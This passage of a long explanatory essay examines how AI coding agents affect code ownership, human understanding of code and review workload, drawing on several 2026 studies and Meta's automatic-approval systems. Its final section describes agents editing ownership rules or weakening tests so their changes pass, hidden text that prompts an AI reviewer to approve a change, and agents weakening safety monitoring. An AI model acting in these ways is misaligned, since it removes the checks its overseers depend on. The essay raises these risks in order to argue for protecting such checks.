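| Largest share | 62% (owner) | 50% (agent) | 81% (owner) | 50.5% (one of the eight) |
| Minor contributors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In the last column, someone who has written a single commit by hand becomes the component's top owner.

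Which column applies can depend on the coding agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) notes that OpenAI Codex commits under the developer's own GitHub login and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry a recognisable mark. Copilot commits under its own name. An owner using Codex could therefore have a share of 81% and an owner using Copilot a share of 31%, even if they supervised identical work.

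Neither figure measures what the owner understands. The 31% figure understates her knowledge if she read all 100 of the agent's commits closely, and the 81% figure greatly overstates it if she merged them unread. Even her original 62 commits are weaker evidence of what she knows once the agent has rewritten the code in them. Counting her reviews too would help only if she read what she approved.

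### How often agents' changes need a fix

Repairing code is another way to learn it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied how often merged agent-written PRs needed repair and who repaired them. They followed 6,774 merged PRs by five agents in 891 popular AIDev repositories and compared them with 5,044 merged human PRs.

They first looked for candidate fixes, which were later PRs that merged in the same repository within 30 days, were labeled as fixes and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every PR changes, such as changelogs.

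Two PRs can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later PR fixed something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the remaining 4,716 pairs. One researcher checked a fresh sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the judge had called direct fixes. Of the 4,505 agent-written PRs with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

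To compare agents with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only pull requests that merged early enough to allow 30 days of follow-up for both groups.

| Author | Merged PRs | PRs with a verified fix | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

The odds of a fix are the number of PRs that had one divided by the number that didn't:

odds ratio = (74 ÷ 1,938) ÷ (95 ÷ 3,968) ≈ 1.6

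Some projects make more fixes overall, so the researchers also compared the two kinds of PR within each of the 218 repositories that had both. The combined odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so agents' odds could be anywhere from about 10% higher to more than double.

The two rates differ by about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged PRs. More than 96% of the agent-written PRs had no verified fix within a month, which fits with the steady revert rates at the company that doubled its output. But the method misses fixes that developers made after more than 30 days, in a different file, or without opening a PR.

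*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that about 24% of later modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code. This is a share of modifications, not of merged PRs, so it doesn't directly contradict the odds ratio of 1.62, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that ratio.

Owners would have had trouble picking out the PRs that later needed a fix. Across all repositories, those PRs had slightly shorter reviews with fewer comments. Within a repository, the clearest sign of a later fix was the number of commits in an agent's PR. A PR with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

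### Who made the fixes

In 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work, the same agent opened the PR that made the repair.

| Author of the original PR | Verified fixes | Fixed by the same agent | Fixed by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 125 | 59.2% | 38.4% |
| Devin | 88 | 72.7% | 23.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 40 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| All agents | 263 | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| People | 110 | – | 89.1% |

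Other agents made the remaining fixes. People usually didn't edit the repairs either. Agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the repair PRs they opened, excluding PRs by Codex, whose commits look like the developer's.

One reading is that agents fix their own mistakes. About half of the fixes made within a month were made in the first week, and owners were free to do other work. It is also normal for authors to fix their own faulty code. In earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, developers fixed roughly half of their own defects.

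The other reading is that people are losing the chances they used to have to learn the code. When a human author leaves a project, an experienced colleague who learned the code while the author was still there can often take over. The researchers point out that an agent that writes a change and then repairs it "leaves no such insider behind". Some teams already work this way. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) explained that when there is a bug, "people cannot understand the code", so the team has an AI find and fix it, then runs tests to check that existing features still work. The team doesn't learn the code by fixing bugs this way, so it is no better prepared for the next one.

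The figures can't show which reading is right, because "the same agent" only means the same product. They don't record who noticed the fault, worked out its cause or read the repair. If Priya traces a wrong refund to a rounding error and tells Codex what to change, she learns almost as much as if she had typed the correction herself, but she learns very little if she pastes in the error message and merges the result.

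The 69.6% is probably also too high. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched the same two sets of PRs for fixes, and the human set ends on 28 June 2025, about a month before the agent set. If an agent-written PR merged in mid-June, they could find a July fix by an agent but not one by a person. Of the 203 agent-written PRs with a verified fix and full follow-up, 129 merged late enough to be affected by this gap. Those 129 include all of Copilot's PRs, which may help explain Copilot's 95%.

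The human set also looks like a small sample. Gao and colleagues collected about 35 times as many human PRs from AIDev's repositories. The two studies used different popularity cut-offs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the search had no other source of human PRs, it would have missed many human repairs. Since people mostly fix people's work, missing those repairs could also have inflated the odds ratio.

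### Who edits the code later

Counting every later change, not just fixes, gives nearly the opposite result. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in 100 AIDev repositories. They tracked each file for at least six months, until the end of January 2026. People made 83.2% of the 1,543 later commits to the agents' files and 93.0% of the later commits to the human files.

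Both results can be true because only 181 of the 1,543 commits to agents' files were bug fixes, and adding features was more common. If agents had made 126 of those fixes (69.6%), people could still have made 83.2% of all the commits by making 1,229 of the other 1,362, or about 90%.

Leaving Codex out of the other study would raise its same-agent share of fixes to about 79%, so the gap isn't explained by Sawada and colleagues leaving Codex out when they chose files. Their way of identifying later authors matters more, because they counted a commit as human unless its name matched a known agent account. Anything Codex committed under a developer's login was therefore counted as that developer's work, and people may have written less than 83.2% of the changes themselves.

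Rahman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two studies by counting later work on one set of code in several ways. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' lines. The agents' largest share by any count was 29.9%, for follow-up PRs to Devin's code within a week of the merge. The researchers conclude that the studies probably disagree because one counted verified fixes and the other counted all later work.

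Their own data suggest that this is only part of the answer. They had language models classify the changes to Devin's code. About 15% of the 88 changes made by agents were bug fixes, compared with about 25% of the 529 made by people. That is roughly 13 fixes by agents and 130 by people, so agents made about one in ten of the fixes, far below the 72.7% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for Devin.

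Timing may explain some of the difference. When Devin modified its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge, and in 14 of the 20 cases that Rahman and colleagues read, the change continued the original task or a series of similar tasks. A search for fixes within 30 days would include much of this follow-up work. The missing human PRs may also explain some of the difference.

People seem to have made most of the later changes to this code, at least under their own names. All of the code dates from before agents' share of PRs rose sharply in 2026, so this may have changed since.

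Frequent human edits to agents' code could show that people still understand it, so infrequent edits could be a bad sign. In their first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as human files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the code may have been stable, or that developers may have avoided it because they found it hard to understand.

### Testing what developers understand

Several experiments tested directly whether participants understood code they had just produced. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers each write one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The participants didn't know that a test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third method that the participant had never seen.

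| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error | Share of finds that came from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | – |

Participants understood code somewhat less well when they wrote it with the chatbot, but they still knew it much better than unfamiliar code. The chatbot also cut their average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. However, they wrote only single methods and were tested soon afterwards. They also had to move the chatbot's code into place themselves, which an agent would have done for them.

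In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave larger tasks to 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, and asked them questions about the code they had written. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. Participants completed more than twice as much of the task with AI.

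The loss was greatest where AI helped most. When writing a set of tests from scratch, master's students who used AI completed far more of the work but answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) comes closest to an owner's situation, because some participants mainly reviewed an agent's edits. In it, 54 computer science students built a small game. One group used an agent that edited the files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write most of the code. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but its members scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference conventionally considered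 large.

Reviewing the agent's edits seemed to help. Seven students who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who let edits through automatically. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average for students who had written their own code. The groups are tiny, the file-by-file group also knew more about web development beforehand, and students may have clicked "accept" without reading the file. Still, this is some evidence that developers learn less from reading an agent's change than from writing it themselves.

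Working code doesn't show that a developer understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few but explained their own well.

None of these experiments involved an owner who had worked on the code for years. Such an owner would already know more about the system than the participants did, and might need to read only the change. But that knowledge goes out of date as agents rewrite the code, and nobody has measured how quickly.

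Priya doesn't need to remember everything, either. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no single developer ever had to understand a whole system, as long as the team together understood enough to change it safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. Priya can forget how the agent formats an invoice. But if other code assumes that refunds never exceed the original payment, she has to know that before she approves a change to refunds.

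### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Developers' sense of ownership weakens as AI does more of the writing. In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), participants programmed with three levels of AI help and felt less ownership of the code as the AI contributed more. They also felt less responsible for the code when the AI gave more than minimal help, though they still felt some responsibility. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used AI considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for those who didn't.

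Yet Seo and colleagues found that participants (30 of them, according to Camargo, 2026) were about equally willing at all three levels to accept accountability for software in real use. This is encouraging, but it shows what people said they would accept, not what they did after a failure. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo imagines a developer who barely looks at an AI-written change before approving it. The change contains a division by zero that prevents a student from enrolling at a university. Approving the code didn't make the developer its author, but somebody still has to restore the service and explain why nobody caught the error. Camargo also warns of what the researcher Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a nearby person who had little control.

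In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The documents generally give users rights to the generated code and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, tells users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Treude considers this arrangement coherent when a person supervises the tool closely, but less clearly adequate when an agent carries out many steps alone.

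Cursor's terms of August 2026 make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a product that evaluates PRs and records the result as an approval. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the ordinary reading of the contract is that users keep this responsibility even when they delegate the evaluation to Cursor's own software. Such terms divide responsibility between the customer and the AI company, but they don't settle whether Priya, Jonas or their manager has to answer for a faulty refund.

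### Can an owner keep the role without the knowledge?

An owner can keep her responsibility and authority long after she has stopped understanding the code. Her employer decides what she is responsible for, and the CODEOWNERS file and branch settings let her block a merge. Her knowledge, however, depends on the work she does, and the experiments suggest that directing an AI maintains it less well than writing code does.

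The loss isn't inevitable. Participants who had written code with a chatbot still found more errors in that code than in code they had never seen, and an owner who diagnoses faults and sometimes rewrites an agent's work may keep enough knowledge to judge the next change. If she only approves the agents' changes, her own files will gradually become unfamiliar. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed a third of the planted errors in unfamiliar code and took nearly three times as long to find each one as in code they had written themselves. Priya would then need more time for each review while agents were sending her more changes. She could still block a faulty change to the billing code, but she might be no more likely to notice the fault than a colleague who had never opened the files.

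## Which changes to owner routing could preserve oversight?

When owners have more changes to review and know less of the code, they need either fewer changes or changes that are easier to judge. Companies and open-source projects are trying both. Most proposals make one condition for oversight easier to meet and another somewhat harder, and researchers have tested only a few.

### Require owners only for critical files

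A project can delete the catch-all `*` line from its CODEOWNERS file and name owners only where a fault would do serious harm, such as in payments, logins and build scripts. If nine of the 24 changes Ines receives each week touch files like these, she could spend 40 minutes on each instead of 30 and still have two of her eight hours left.

The other 15 changes no longer need approval from someone who knows the code, and if the project requires no approvals, the author may be the only person who sees them. The proposal therefore gives owners more time for critical code but weakens the other conditions everywhere else.

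Assigning owners to fewer files may not make those owners more attentive. Lulla and colleagues found similar rates of owner review in projects with owners for nearly everything and projects with owners for very little, although those owners may not have been overloaded. Reviewers seem to like having less to cover, though. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents had narrowed the part of the codebase they review, and they ranked this about as helpful as setting aside more time.

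A file's location is also an imperfect guide to risk. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some types of change.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
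| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

A list of critical files would cover the last row well. It would do little for restructuring, which can happen anywhere in the code. Restructuring is also where AI authorship made the most difference, though that difference may be overstated because the question about AI always came second and was specifically about *human* explanation.

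The alternative is to route each change by its own risk. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) suggests sending documentation edits to junior developers or bots and system-level changes to experienced reviewers. Meta already scores every change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But if owners saw only the flagged changes, they would miss the other 40% of incident-causing changes.

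### Assign by team, expertise or workload

Naming a team as the owner lets its members share a queue, but each member may assume somebody else will do the review. Psychologists call this the bystander effect.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested this and two other ideas in randomised trials at Meta, where software suggests reviewers and the person who wrote the change chooses among them.

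| Trial | What changed | Effect on who reviews | Time in review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2022, 82,000 changes | Suggestions drew on reviewing history and other signals, not mainly on who had edited the code | The top suggestion took part in 52.5% of reviews, up from 43.4% | No significant change |
| Winter 2023, 28,000 authors | The software ranked busy reviewers lower | The top suggestion had 18% less review work | No significant change |
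| Spring 2023, 12,500 authors | If an author named only a team, the software also assigned one of the top three candidates at random | One named person had the task | 11.6% shorter |

The second trial tested load-aware assignment most directly, and its result was modest. A simulation on past reviews had predicted that the top suggested reviewer's workload would fall by 73%. In practice, change authors often skipped a suggested reviewer who had time but didn't know the code, and they picked the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%. Their judgement protected the second condition, knowledge of the code, and a system that assigned reviewers without giving authors a choice would lose that protection.

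Results elsewhere were mixed. According to Rigby and colleagues, Microsoft cut review time by 14% to 21%, depending on the project, by taking reviewers' open reviews into account. Ericsson examined a similar system's suggestions for 47 changes, concluded that the system would reduce neither delay nor workload, and dropped it.

The third trial suggests that a project should assign each change to one reviewer, even if a whole team owns the file. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so the time saved apparently came from starting sooner.

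When Meta's software predicted who would review a change, the number of earlier changes a candidate had made to the same files accounted for only 4.9% of its predictive power, compared with 33.9% for the time the candidate had spent looking at the author's previous work. Knowing the code may still be important, because the software wasn't predicting who would find the most faults in a change.

All three trials took place before agents wrote a large share of changes, so they don't show how well these methods work when every qualified reviewer already has as many reviews as they can handle.

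### Make submitters do more before review

By February 2026, GitHub let open-source maintainers accept PRs only from collaborators, people the project has added who can change its code directly. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the controls that followed. Since 17 June, maintainers have been able to cap how many non-draft PRs each non-collaborator can have open at once. Since 28 October, they have been able to exempt accounts above a chosen age or with a chosen number of merged PRs in the repository.

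A cap like DataFusion's limit of three protects maintainers' time. It doesn't limit collaborators, so it wouldn't help Ines, whose extra changes all come from colleagues. It also isn't a security measure. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that the projects already trusted.

The curl project instead screens PRs with automated tests, and no one reviews a PR until it has passed all 200 test jobs. Curl's lead developer says PRs haven't been a problem. This approach saves reviewers time without excluding newcomers, but it depends on tests this thorough.

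Some projects also set written rules for AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. A larger follow-up, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), covered policies from 245 of the 2,000 most-starred repositories, or about one in eight, and from 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 14.9% banned AI-written code and 43.4% made the contributor responsible for it.

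A policy gives maintainers grounds for closing a bad PR quickly, but it can't show that a contributor understood the code. Under the policy of the terminal program Ghostty, people shouldn't contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. Maintainers can check this only by asking, which takes the time the rule was meant to save. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in these policies. The most common were closing PRs (91) and banning users (39), and both usually require somebody to notice the problem first.

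Disclosure rules don't give owners a consistent signal either. RustPython requires a tag naming the AI tool in each commit message, while the Requests project tells contributors to remove tags that list an AI as co-author. Still, explicit AI policies may help. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Chen and others that found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects that adopted them.

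Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written PR, 66.5% of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted its tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Many said they would postpone or skip a PR with a vague AI-generated description (64.9%) or a very large PR that nobody had broken into parts (51.0%). In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written PR, twice the share who did so for human-written PRs.

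An agent can satisfy some of these conditions in seconds by writing a clear description and tests that pass. Evidence tied to a particular risk is harder to fake. One respondent wanted database changes to come with the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table used for testing and instructions for undoing the change. Having a person answerable for the code after the merge is useful too, but a promise to maintain it is easy to make. A company can enforce that promise by putting the submitter on call for failures, but an open-source project can't force a volunteer to keep maintaining the code.

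### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers which strategies, apart from using AI, had helped most with review. Each respondent could pick two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
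| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Improve how changes reach reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
| Improve how reviewers decide what to look at first | 17% | 8% |

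The two most popular strategies give the author more work. Better routing came sixth, but fewer people had tried it. If respondents picked only strategies they knew, about 46% of those familiar with better routing chose it, compared with 72% for explaining the author's intent and 66% for self-review. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions, which aren't in the table, would rank highest at 83%, though only 12% had encountered them.

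These are opinions about what helped, not measurements, but they still make sense given the four conditions. An explanation of intent saves an owner from working it out herself, and self-review may remove mistakes before she opens the change. With either practice, she can still see the change and stop it.

### Let AI review first

In an AI-first process, an AI reviewer examines the change, and the author or the author's agent deals with its comments before a person reviews the change. Respondents preferred this to the other AI strategies that Newman and colleagues asked about, and 69% had used it or seen it used.

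AI review doesn't seem to have solved the workload problem. None of the survey's four measures of how much respondents used or encountered AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools make matters worse, and these reviewers might have been further behind without them.

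*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed PRs in 207 GitHub projects as they moved from human review to AI-assisted and then agentic review. In two of the three adoption patterns, the involvement of AI agents was associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality. Tools and projects also varied, so the association may not be causal, but it suggests that a project shouldn't treat faster decisions as a sign of closer examination.

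AI reviewers can also create work. Among respondents who answered about AI comments, 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said they were too long or complex at least half the time. AI comments can also narrow a person's search for faults, as the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggested. Running the AI before submission and letting the author resolve its comments could reduce both problems, because the owner would read the corrected code without a list of comments to follow. The owner may still review the code less carefully if she knows an AI has checked it.

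*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Meta's ARCTIC system, which offers authors an AI-assisted self-review of eligible changes. The author then attests that the change is correct, and the change either merges by a streamlined route or goes to a colleague for later review. If the colleague sees it only after the merge, the first and fourth conditions fail, because she can ask for a repair but can't stop the change.

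### Approve low-risk changes automatically

Meta's RADAR system can approve and merge changes without human review. Adams and colleagues explain that the company built it because each developer was producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, and the changes had about doubled in size. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was also falling.

Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from runbooks, prewritten instructions for a type of task such as removing unused code. RADAR handles them in stages:

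1. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and had few of its changes reverted or rejected. It also has a daily limit on automatic merges.
2. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by a US financial reporting law, and code that needs additional reviews.
3. The risk score must put the change among the safest 50% for a trusted runbook, or the safest 20% for others.
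4. A language model reads the change and sorts its parts into safe and risky categories. If it finds anything risky, or its confidence is below eight out of ten, a person reviews the change.
5. An approved change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Changes submitted by people normally have to be among the safest 5%. Some merge and get a human review afterwards, while others need none.

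RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the revert rate for the changes it reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth. They also say experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

The system clearly works at scale, but those rates don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the earlier example of Meta's risk score, removing the riskiest 10% of changes would leave the rest with less than half the average incident rate before any review. The reported rates also cover every change RADAR *reviewed*, including the 38% it didn't merge. If none of those merged another way, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, which is still low.

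The reported time savings need care too. Adams and colleagues say the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took that much longer.

A fairer test would have people who know the code review a random 1% of the changes RADAR was about to approve. If those reviewers rarely found anything serious, Meta would have good evidence that it could do without their review. Adams and colleagues don't report a test like this.

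Automatic approval gives up the first condition, since a person may never see the change before it merges. Someone can still stop the change during the delay, but only if somebody is watching. Owners should have more time for riskier changes, although Adams and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers used it that way. Owners may also become less familiar with code that changes without them. The researchers consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far, partly because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they warn that the loss may not remain acceptable as the system covers more code.

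### Should people stop reviewing code?

Monperrus goes much further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that people should no longer have to review most changes. He claims that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost, that requiring people to review agents' code provides little assurance and can't keep up, and that human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. The company StrongDM has put a similar idea into practice. Newman and colleagues quote its instruction to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

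Considerable evidence supports his second claim. Reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues missed each planted bug about half the time, and the company that doubled its output handled much of the extra work with silent approvals before it shifted toward automated review. If an owner barely reads most changes, her approval mainly adds delay. A good AI reviewer doesn't tire and might provide a better check.

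Monperrus's position is less absolute than his title suggests. He would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This is close to requiring owners only for critical files. His first claim is also less settled than he makes it sound, because he says researchers still need to run a controlled comparison of how well agents and people find defects.

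The main reply is that tests can't determine whether the company should make a change. Suppose someone asks an agent to let customers receive refunds larger than their original payment, as a goodwill gesture. The agent writes the code and tests, another agent checks both, and everything works as requested. Priya might still reject the change because it invites fraud or breaks an agreement with the card company. An AI reviewer could raise these concerns if it had the relevant information, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the company wants the feature.

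In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 26% said that at least half the time they encountered changes that were unimportant or unnecessary.

Monperrus answers a similar objection by saying that design documents, product decisions and separate architecture reviews are better places for this judgement. He may be right, since a PR arrives only after somebody has spent time building it. But this works only if those earlier discussions happen, and many respondents said authors now discuss design less before review. A team that drops human review without restoring those discussions may have nobody deciding what its agents should build.

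### Keep the gate out of the agent's reach

Each of these proposals depends on a rule, such as a list of owners, a cap on PRs, a risk threshold or a set of tests. An agent that can edit the rule can remove the check it enforces, even if the agent is only trying to finish its task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

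Rules that rely on an agent's cooperation are weaker than those that software enforces. Under the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, fully autonomous agents must stop and remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys the policy, whereas GitHub enforces a cap on open pull requests even if the agent ignores it.

Tests need protection as well, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. Meta doesn't let RADAR automatically merge changes from runbooks with "test" in their names, so that a person oversees changes to the testing system. Someone can also hide text in a change that instructs an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges this weakness, and no complete defence exists.

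A project can reduce these risks by requiring a person to approve changes to the CODEOWNERS file, the tests and the AI reviewer's instructions. It can also give agents accounts that can't change the repository's settings. Otherwise, an agent running on Jonas's computer may have all the access he has, and if he is an administrator, the agent may be able to turn off the requirement for Priya's approval.
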